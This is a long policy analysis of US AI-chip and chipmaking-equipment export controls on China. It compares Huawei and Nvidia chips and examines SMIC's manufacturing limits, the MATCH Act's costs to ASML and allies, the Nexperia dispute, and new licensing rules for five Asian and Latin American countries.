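China's 10% share leaves out chips that its companies rent in other countries. A rough calculation shows how much difference these make. Five leading designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate also held earlier and continued into 2026, the world had about 40 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2026, of which China had about 4 million. The forecast of rentals for 2026 would add another 1 million:

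(4 million + 1 million) ÷ 40 million = 12.5%

By these figures, rentals reduce the American advantage from about seven to one to about six to one. The roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia sold in China in its third quarter add only 0.2 percentage points. If China could buy its full allowance of nearly 900,000, those chips would add about two points, almost as much as rentals.

Chinese developers have repeatedly complained of a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. The Alibaba scientist who gave China at most a 20% chance of taking the lead also said that serving customers used up most of his company's computing power,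 whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

Chinese companies' complaints about a chip shortage are fairly good evidence that the shortage is real, because Beijing wants to show that the controls have failed, which gives the companies reason to play the problem down. The complaints are not good evidence of how much the shortage has slowed them, since a company may also blame it to excuse a disappointing model.

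### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei's Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, can perform about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia's B300 can perform about 14,000 trillion. Their total processing performance (TPP) is therefore:

- Ascend 950: 2,000 × 4 = 8,000
- B300: 14,000 × 4 = 56,000

This matches the sevenfold difference found in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The difference is smaller with 8-bit numbers. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, which would make it five times as powerful as an Ascend 950.

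| Chip | Year of main release | TPP | H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 | 0.76 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 56,000 | 3.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 |

The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than its predecessor. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noticed the drop in Huawei's published plans and thought it might point to manufacturing problems. CFR estimated that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected that ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. The drop in TPP may overstate the problem, because Huawei designed the 950 for the shorter number formats that newer models use.

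Huawei has since moved up the release of its next chips. The Ascend 960DT, for training models and generating their answers, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Another version should follow in the third quarter. Huawei says each will be about twice as powerful as its predecessor. That would give them a TPP of about 16,000, roughly the same as the H100, which was released five years earlier.

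Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its planned "SuperPoD" systems will link 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia connects 72 at full speed in one rack. Somala and Bye explain that Huawei cannot give thousands of chips equally fast links, so chips far apart exchange data more slowly. Using more chips also takes more electricity, but China has plenty of it.

### How many chips Huawei can make

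Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip would have about a seventh of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total output would provide roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output.

This would still be rapid growth for Huawei, which reportedly made only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even if every chip in 2026 were an Ascend 950, the total would be 750,000 H100-equivalents. Khawam's comparison of the cap on H200 sales with Chinese output implies a much lower total, roughly 450,000. How important American sales look therefore depends on which estimate of Chinese production is used.

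Huawei says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that customers prefer Huawei's chips, because the US and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales. Huawei has also admitted it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

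Most of Huawei's chips depend on SMIC, which makes the Ascend 910C with a 7-nanometre process, about the level TSMC reached in 2018. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers with older machines that use light of 193 nanometres. To get small enough features, it splits a layer's pattern into several parts and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes time and can spoil some of the chips. If a process needed 20 extra passes and each spoiled 2% of the chips, only two-thirds would survive:

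0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

SMIC does not publish its yield on AI chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Later that year TechInsights found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor with a denser process, though still less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

Phones compete with AI chips for this scarce capacity. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). Geopolitechs, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that Huawei had three chip plants under construction, which together would have more capacity than SMIC's comparable lines.

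### Memory and lithography

Building more logic chip factories will not produce more AI chips if Huawei runs out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as Huawei's bottleneck. Huawei had a stock of finished dies, including some from TSMC, but too little memory to go with them. The American controls of December 2024 had cut off the main foreign suppliers.

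Huawei has responded by developing its own HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* lists the first Ascend 950's memory speed as up to 1.6 terabytes per second, a third of the H200's 4.8. Slow memory particularly limits text generation, because the chip must keep reading the model's weights. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow, but not by enough to close the gap with Nvidia this decade.

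China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Somala and Bye expect Chinese machines to have little effect until after 2030, because a factory needs many reliable machines.

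Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. This packs more transistors into the same area without printing smaller ones. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

### Why the gap in models is so much smaller

A sevenfold shortage of computing power does not mean that China should be seven years behind. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, or cut it to roughly a third in a year. Computing capacity is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these make a given level about seven times easier to reach each year:

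2.8 × 2.5 = 7

If everything else were equal, a country with a seventh of America's computing power would therefore be about a year behind. The measured gaps are mostly shorter. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that something else is making up for part of the shortage, so the small gap in models does not prove that chips are unimportant.

One explanation is that China gets around the controls with smuggled and rented chips. If these make up almost half of its computing power, as Grunewald estimates, losing all of them would put Chinese models about four months further behind, by the same calculation. A four-month gap would become eight months, close to the nine that Ahmed and Parekh mention.

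The controls take effect slowly because chips last for years and the US government let Nvidia sell fairly powerful ones to China until October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. In 2024 about a million Nvidia chips still reached China legally, according to Epoch AI, though many were weaker H20s. Chinese developers have therefore not yet had to rely mainly on chips that Huawei made under the current controls.

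The shortage may also limit the use of models more than their training. Training is a temporary job to which a company can give priority, while each new customer needs computing power every day. Suppose an American developer has seven times as many chips as a Chinese one but spends a tenth of its computing power on training its best model, while the Chinese developer spends half:

(7 × 0.1) ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 1.4

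The American model would have only 1.4 times as much computing power behind it. To achieve this, the Chinese company would have to serve fewer customers and run fewer experiments, which is the problem the Alibaba scientist described. On this account, the controls do more to slow the spread of Chinese AI through the economy and the armed forces than to weaken the best Chinese model.

American companies prefer to attribute Chinese progress to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one and saves a follower much of the cost of discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their defences against it. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the claim that Chinese progress rests entirely on distillation, because Moonshot released it after those defences had tightened. Moonshot also attributes the improved performance of its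 earlier Kimi K3 to original changes in the model's design. That is evidence of real skill, but Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers collected before the defences tightened.

Money may matter as much as any of this. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, attributes the long-term gap more to economics than to ability in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. American developers earn more from customers, so they can invest more in the next model. Controls contribute to that difference if Chinese companies lack the chips to serve paying users, but American companies would also earn more abroad for other reasons.

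### Studies of the controls' effect

Researchers have looked for changes around the dates when the United States tightened its rules. The best test would be to compare China with an identical country that faced no controls, but no such country exists.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) used this approach on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted how often programmers "forked" projects related to language models, meaning they copied them to use or change. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. It was largest around controls that directly restricted access to advanced chips.

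Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted relatively more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. This supports the view that scarcity encouraged invention. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, makes a similar argument and adds that some Chinese developers have begun training models on domestic chips.

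The GitHub result is an association, and other events could have contributed to it. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a week after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, and programmers would have rushed to copy code for R1 even without the rule. Forks also measure interest in code rather than ability. Even if chip scarcity led Chinese researchers to more efficient methods, they published many of these methods, so American developers with more chips could use them too.

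A second approach starts from the hardware. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined how far export denials could separate buyers from Nvidia's best chips. The size of that gap depends heavily on the rule. The B300 has about 24 times the TPP of the H20, but only 3.5 times that of the H200:

- 56,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 24
- 56,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 3.5

Such comparisons measure how much the rules nominally withhold, without accounting for how far a buyer can compensate with more chips, better software or smuggling.

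Somala and Bye come closer to isolating the effect on chipmaking because they trace a specific mechanism. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, which they say gives Nvidia a twofold advantage. The total gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 is sevenfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for other causes, such as chip size and design. The controls may contribute to some of these too, since poor yields make large chips expensive. But Huawei would probably still be behind Nvidia even with TSMC's machines.

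These studies give good reason to think that the controls restrict Chinese hardware and have changed what Chinese researchers work on. None gives a credible estimate of how many months the controls have delayed Chinese models.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, three months before the main controls, so those controls did not cause China's first big step towards advanced manufacturing. But earlier American restrictions may have helped. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, which left SMIC as Huawei's best remaining manufacturer and gave it a rich customer with excellent engineers.

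The controls give Chinese chipmakers more customers and a stronger reason to invest, but also deprive them of the machines and memory they need. The first effect is clearest in Huawei's sales. In 2024, when Nvidia could still sell weakened chips freely in China, it delivered about five times as many chips there as Huawei made. Two years later Huawei had become the larger supplier, though Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia contributed.

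Sales are an unreliable guide to Chinese manufacturing, though, because TSMC unknowingly supplied so many of Huawei's dies. Cottier and Bye put total sales by the end of March 2026 at 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, which contain two dies each, and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which contain one:

(907,000 × 2) + 600,000 ≈ 2.4 million dies

TSMC made between 2 million and 3 million dies of this type through the Sophgo orders. Some failed in packaging, and SMIC also made some dies of this type, but TSMC's could account for most of the total. Much of Huawei's growth up to early 2026 may therefore have come from dies obtained despite the controls, rather than from Chinese progress in manufacturing. The Ascend 950 is a better test of SMIC because it is a new design that cannot use the old dies.

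The second effect shows in SMIC's slow progress. Between 2022 and late 2025, SMIC moved from 7 nanometres to not quite 5, while TSMC moved from 5 to 2. Chinese factories have expanded much faster in older chips, for which they can still buy most of the machines. This contrast suggests that the loss of equipment has so far slowed advanced chipmaking more than the extra demand has helped it. That could change in the 2030s if current investment in Chinese memory and lithography produces machines that work well.

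### What to watch until the end of 2028

Foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027. The rule will be the best test yet of whether a shortage of computing power holds back Chinese models, provided BIS enforces it and grants few licences.

Rented chips make up about 1 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies can use. By the same rough calculation, losing them would lengthen the average gap by only one to two months. A developer that did half its work on rented chips would fall about four months further behind. The effect should be clearer in the second half of 2027, because many models released early that year will have finished training before the deadline.

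American efforts to stop distillation began at about the same time and could also widen the gap. Comparing Chinese developers would help separate the two causes. Losing rented chips should mainly hurt companies that rented heavily. Better defences against distillation should hurt those that relied on American models' answers, even if they have plenty of chips at home.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
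|---|---|
| Former renters fall behind other Chinese developers | Computing power limits Chinese models, and rentals had weakened the controls |
| All Chinese developers fall behind by a similar amount | Distillation or money mattered more than rentals |
| Models keep pace, but prices rise and companies ration access | The controls limit use more than training |
| Models keep pace and access stays cheap | China has found other chips, or needs fewer than the estimates assume |
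| The gap widens only from 2028, as older Nvidia chips wear out | The controls work with a long delay |

Chinese developers may already be rationing chips. 佘 points out that they released only fast, cheap models and no flagships from late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October. A chip shortage might explain this, but it could also be a commercial choice.

To compare American and Chinese models, researchers will need private tests and some access to unreleased American models. If American companies stop releasing their best models, the gap between the two countries' public models will shrink even if Chinese developers make no progress.

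Taking apart new Ascend chips to see who made the dies and memory will provide the most useful evidence on chipmaking. If the Ascend 960DT arrives in early 2027 and Huawei ships millions of them with Chinese memory, the controls will have held back Chinese chipmaking less than Epoch AI expects. If shipments stay small once Huawei runs out of TSMC dies, its earlier growth will look more like a result of getting those dies through Sophgo. If a Chinese EUV machine produces working chips by 2028, that would mean the controls had delayed China less than American officials hoped. It would not show whether China would have built the machine without the controls, but records of when the project received its money and staff would help answer that question.

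## What the controls cost allies and supply chains

American controls on chipmaking equipment work only if the Netherlands and Japan keep similar ones, because companies there make many of the machines China needs. That gives both countries influence over American policy but exposes them to lost sales and Chinese retaliation. ASML earns about €9 billion a year in China, and a bill close to passing in Congress would put most of that at risk. The controls can also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI. In 2025, an American rule about company ownership helped set off a dispute that stopped a Honda factory in Mexico within a month.

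### Why the controls need partners

Suppose a Chinese factory wants ten etching machines at $5 million each, and both an American and a Japanese company can supply them. If the United States bans the sale but Japan does not, the American company loses $50 million in sales and the factory buys from the Japanese company instead, which American officials call backfilling. China loses a little time, and the Japanese company has more money to develop its next machine.

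A control on EUV machines needs only one foreign government's support, because ASML is the only supplier. Etching, coating and inspection machines come from several countries, so every government with a capable supplier has to take part. Each government that joins also gives the remaining ones more reason to stay out, since their companies could pick up the sales that others lose.

Servicing matters as much as new sales because chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. A ban on servicing gradually reduces what a factory can already make, so it hurts China sooner than a ban on new machines, which limits how fast the factory can grow. It also takes income from the manufacturer on machines it sold years ago.

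### The Netherlands and Japan

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Its Chinese customers buy deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light and print larger features. The most capable of these, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC uses immersion machines to make its 7-nanometre chips.

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. After American pressure, the Netherlands began requiring them for some immersion machines that September. When BIS extended its own rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had similar controls.

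ASML's exposure to China looks different depending on the measure. Chinese buyers took 33% of the machines it sold in 2025, but 27% of its total revenue, which includes servicing, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. ASML expects a figure of about 20% for 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. That looks like a retreat from China, but ASML's total sales have grown quickly. The company forecast sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, about 36% more than in 2025 at the midpoint, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). Its Chinese revenue is therefore roughly:

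- 2025: (€44.5 billion ÷ 1.36) × 27% ≈ €8.8 billion
- 2026: €44.5 billion × 20% ≈ €8.9 billion

So ASML is selling about as much to China as before, and nearly all its growth has come from elsewhere.

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, depends even more on China, where it made about 40% of its ¥2.4 trillion of sales in the year to March 2025. American companies still sell many machines in China, but they face stricter limits on which factories they may supply and service.

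### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers want to close the remaining gaps between U.S. controls and those of allies. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026. They introduced it on 13 April (U.S. Congress, 2026).

The proposed MATCH Act would have the Commerce Department identify "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make, such as immersion lithography machines. Nobody could sell or service that equipment anywhere in China, except at factories controlled by American or allied companies. Stricter limits would apply to every plant run by the Chinese companies SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. The countrywide ban is meant to stop buyers from ordering through front companies, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office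 of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

Allies would get 150 days to bring their controls into line. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) says they would have to match the American rules by then. According to the sponsors' summary, they would only have to "demonstrate progress", and a national security waiver could give them more time. If they failed, Commerce would have to apply American law to foreign machines that contain American components or depend on American software or technology. It could do so fairly easily with ASML, whose Californian subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its machines.

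Supporters of the bill say the current arrangement is both ineffective and unfair to American companies. Chris McGuire, who also opposes selling AI chips to China, endorsed the bill and noted that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second-largest. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, said foreign suppliers had been able to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

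The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding on controls that apply outside its borders. Its foreign ministry told Politico that such measures were "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese state outlet presents these remarks as support for Beijing's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, but the Dutch government already restricts some of the same machines and is not asking for unrestricted sales to China.

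On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might have to wait until next year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was flying to Washington to argue against it. That evening, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill with the act included. The text puts pressure on allies to stop servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories, according to Techkoll. The defence bill still needed final votes on 9 December. If President Trump signs it by the end of the month and the 150 days start then, the deadline for allies will fall around the end of May 2027.

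### What the bill would cost, and whom

The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, which is most of its Chinese business, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The real loss would probably be smaller for now, because ASML cannot make enough machines for its other customers. Sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Gore-Langton wrote in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026), and customers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028. If ASML could sell three-quarters of the affected output elsewhere, it would lose about $2.25 billion (€1.9 billion) a year, or roughly 4% of its sales. The loss would be much larger in a slump, when spare machines have no other buyers, and ASML cannot shift its income from servicing machines in China to other customers.

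ASML also argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology, as its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October. The same week, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said Chinese lithography companies had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are consistent if Chinese factories neglect local suppliers because they can still buy from ASML. But Beijing had already told chip factories in December 2025 to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese companies, according to CSIS. A foreign ban would add to that pressure, though Chinese lithography companies meet only about 1% of the country's needs and could not replace ASML for years.

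The bill could also make memory more expensive, because CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines. If losing parts and servicing cut CXMT's output by a third, the world would lose roughly 3% of its DRAM during a shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand from AI data centres. Beijing has called the measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). For the bill's supporters, however, weakening CXMT is part of the purpose. Its factories help hold down the price of ordinary memory, but they could also help China get round the controls, because Huawei needs Chinese high-bandwidth memory for its AI chips.

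Cooperation faces legal obstacles too. The Dutch and Japanese governments can control goods not covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on lists of sensitive goods by consensus. Both adopted national controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, although CSIS writes that they cannot go beyond the Wassenaar lists. Further controls would take time, possibly more than 150 days. BIS is also badly placed to negotiate them, because it has lost many experienced staff and cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments.

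China can punish companies for complying with American export controls. In April 2026 it issued regulations that let it take countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. ASML might therefore face penalties in China if it stopped servicing machines because of an American order, but it could lose access to American components if it continued.

### Foreign-owned factories in China

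Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC built large factories in China before the controls and need American permission to keep supplying them with equipment. Samsung's Xi'an factory makes about 40% of the company's flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. TSMC's Nanjing plant has only about 3% of the company's capacity and makes older chips at 16 and 28 nanometres.

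BIS gave the three companies one-year exemptions when it issued the October 2022 rules. It later made them "validated end users", a status with no end date that let their Chinese plants receive approved equipment without separate licences. In August and September 2025 BIS withdrew that status, effective 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

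Shortly before the deadline, Washington approved a year of equipment shipments to the South Korean companies' plants, and TSMC announced a similar approval on 1 January 2026. The approvals avoided immediate disruption, but the companies need new permission for 2027. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and runs for decades, so annual approvals make planning hard. Plants that cannot upgrade will also become less competitive each year, even if production never stops.

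South Korea and Taiwan have less room to object than the Netherlands. Their companies can't easily move their factories out of China, and selling them to Chinese buyers would give China working production lines. A sudden cut in supplies would also hurt American customers. If SK Hynix has about a third of the DRAM market, its Wuxi plant makes roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM. This mutual dependence probably explains why Washington has kept granting exceptions, and why the MATCH Act would exempt allied-controlled plants from its countrywide ban. But the exemption covers only that ban, and BIS could still refuse to renew the plants' licences.

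### How the Nexperia dispute spread

Nexperia, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple transistors and diodes that often cost a few cents each. A car contains hundreds of them, in parts such as window motors and airbags. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe and sends about 70% of its output to China for packaging. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that the United States placed on the Entity List in December 2024.

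The listing did not apply to Nexperia until 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. American officials had warned the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to qualify for an exemption, according to documents a Dutch court later released.

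On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. It let him block or reverse important decisions at Nexperia for a year, though Wingtech still owned the shares. Karremans said he feared that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. The following week, at the request of Nexperia's European executives, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in the company under independent management.

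On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese plant and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. The European factories still had wafers, but much of the packaging they relied on was in China and could no longer supply foreign customers. Nexperia's managers then stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in a dispute over payment and control, which threatened supplies to customers in China too.

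Car makers could not switch suppliers quickly. Other companies make similar parts, but a car maker has to test a replacement before using it in brakes or steering, and the tests can take months. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and reduced output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the shortage would cut its annual operating profit by ¥150 billion, or about $1 billion.

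After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China began exempting Nexperia's civilian exports from its export ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But the company's ownership remained unsettled. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended, and the European and Chinese parts of the company were still at odds.

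CSIS says American pressure led "in part" to the Dutch intervention, which is fair. Karremans also had his own reasons, and Beijing chose to retaliate against a whole supply chain. Still, the American rule made Nexperia's ownership an urgent problem. A month after BIS issued the rule, workers in Mexico could not build cars because they were short of parts unrelated to AI.

### Licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

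The November 2026 rule puts the burden of preventing diversion on five countries that mostly buy AI chips or host data centres. Local companies now need a licence for advanced chips, but American-owned ones don't if their shipments are reported.

This difference gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American rival each spend $100 million on buildings and power connections for a data centre, financed at 8% a year. If the Malaysian company waits three months longer for its chips, it pays about $2 million in interest on an empty building:

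$100 million × 8% × 0.25 = $2 million

A supplier that needs a licence may lose customers who cannot wait for it. A Malaysian bank that wants to keep its data with a local company would have nothing to do with smuggling, but its supplier would still need the licence.

BIS says the five countries present an unusually high risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence. Known cases make four of the choices understandable. Megaspeed is in Singapore, Malaysia's trade statistics with China show a large gap, the alleged buyer in the Supermicro case is in Bangkok, and a Shanghai start-up rented chips in Indonesia. Brazil is harder to explain. BIS may be worried about Chinese companies' plans there, such as the large data centre that TikTok announced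 for the state of Ceará in 2025, but these are not evidence of smuggling.

Before the new rule, Singapore's government had tried to cooperate without accepting that American law bound it. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but would not let companies use deception to evade them. He also said that chips physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Companies there accounted for a much larger share of Nvidia's billing because many of the chips billed to them went straight to other countries.

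Malaysia introduced its own export permits in July 2025 and wants to keep Chinese suppliers. It is building two national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, Techkoll reported in December 2026. That protects Malaysia against losing either supplier, but it costs more than a single system and could make American officials more suspicious.

Washington also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with penalties such as import restrictions, but the Bureau of Industry and Security does not define that phrase in the rule's summary. The phrase could cover a government that deliberately ignores smuggling or one that lacks enough inspectors to find it. Import restrictions could punish furniture or clothing exporters for the conduct of a few data centre companies.

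A clear standard would make the threat more useful. For instance, if Washington asked for prompt access to data centres and answers to requests for shipping records, a government could show that it had complied. Without a clear standard, officials might find it safer to turn away all Chinese customers, including those the American rule still allows.

### Losses at American companies

Nvidia's losses in 2025 are the easiest to measure. After Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. It also said the ban prevented $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and would cost about $8 billion in the next:

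$2.5 billion + $8 billion = $10.5 billion in lost sales

Nvidia reported about $91 billion of revenue for those two quarters, so the ban reduced its sales by roughly a tenth. The $4.5 billion charge is a cost, so it is not part of the lost sales. Lost sales also overstate lost profit, because Nvidia would have had to pay to make the chips.

Jensen Huang's estimate that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year is a poor measure of what American controls have cost, because Beijing has also told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. In November 2026, while American licences were still available, Nvidia expected to sell no more Hopper chips in China.

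Equipment makers face similar losses. Applied Materials, the largest American one, said in October 2025 that the affiliates rule would cut its revenue by $600 million, or about 2%, over the following year. The United States suspended the rule a month later, which should have spared the company most of that loss.

A 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and three colleagues looked at many suppliers together. They identified American companies that sold to Chinese firms newly placed under export controls and compared the suppliers' share prices with what movements in the wider market would have predicted. The suppliers' shares fell by an extra 2.5% on average, or $857 million per company. Losses across all affected suppliers came to $130 billion, which implies about 150 of them:

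$130 billion ÷ $857 million ≈ 152

Crosignani and colleagues also found that suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and did not replace the lost business with new customers elsewhere. The suppliers' bank borrowing, profitability and employment fell. The $130 billion reflects losses that investors expected over many years, so it is not comparable with one year's sales. It covers controls on many kinds of technology. Companies selling competing products may have gained.

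The November rule threatens a newer business, renting AI chips to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s gives a rough idea of the sums involved. It cost $1.2 billion for the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s, or $35,000 each. If Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents at that price, the contracts are worth:

1,000,000 × $35,000 = $35 billion

The real total is probably lower, because many of the rented chips are older and cheaper. BIS may also license some deals, and operators can find other customers while chips are scarce. Most of these data centres are in Asia, so local investors and banks will bear much of the loss.

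### Whether the benefits justify the costs

Supporters of the controls want the United States and its allies to keep a lead in AI that could decide a military contest. They do not claim that the controls pay for themselves financially. China's shortage of advanced chips is the best evidence that the policy has had an effect, but some controls are better supported than others.

Equipment controls have a good record, since SMIC has advanced slowly without EUV machines. They also cost allied companies the most. A narrow ban on servicing the lines where SMIC makes advanced chips would put much less of ASML's revenue at risk than a countrywide ban on immersion machines, many of which make ordinary chips. But inspectors would have to check that SMIC did not move machines from an old line to a new one. The case for the broader ban depends on how often Chinese companies move machines this way, and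 the bill's supporters have published little evidence about that.

The affiliates rule did less good relative to the harm it caused. It closed an obvious loophole, but by the time Washington suspended it, the Nexperia dispute had disrupted car production and the rule had done little to limit Chinese access. For the five countries that now need licences, whether the requirement does more good than harm will depend on how many diverted chips it stops and how long honest buyers have to wait, and BIS could publish both figures.

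CSIS argues that each restriction also reduces leverage over China, which depends less on Western equipment once it has replaced it. This is a good argument against restrictions that China can quickly get around, but it is less convincing for EUV machines, which China has not managed to copy despite years of trying.

Washington could reduce its allies' objections by sharing the cost. It might buy machines that companies had built for Chinese customers, or help resell them, or guarantee South Korean plants licences for several years. The sponsors' summary of the MATCH Act mentions diplomacy and a waiver but no compensation.

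### Pax Silica

The main forum for cooperation on these supply chains is Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025. Members sign a declaration promising to cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Singapore was among the first to sign. By November 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, including the European Union, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Voice of America.

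Taiwan, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, takes part in the chip supply group as a "Non-Signatory Participant", probably because most of the signatories do not recognise it as a state. It can join projects but is not a full member. In January 2026, it endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement with the United States.

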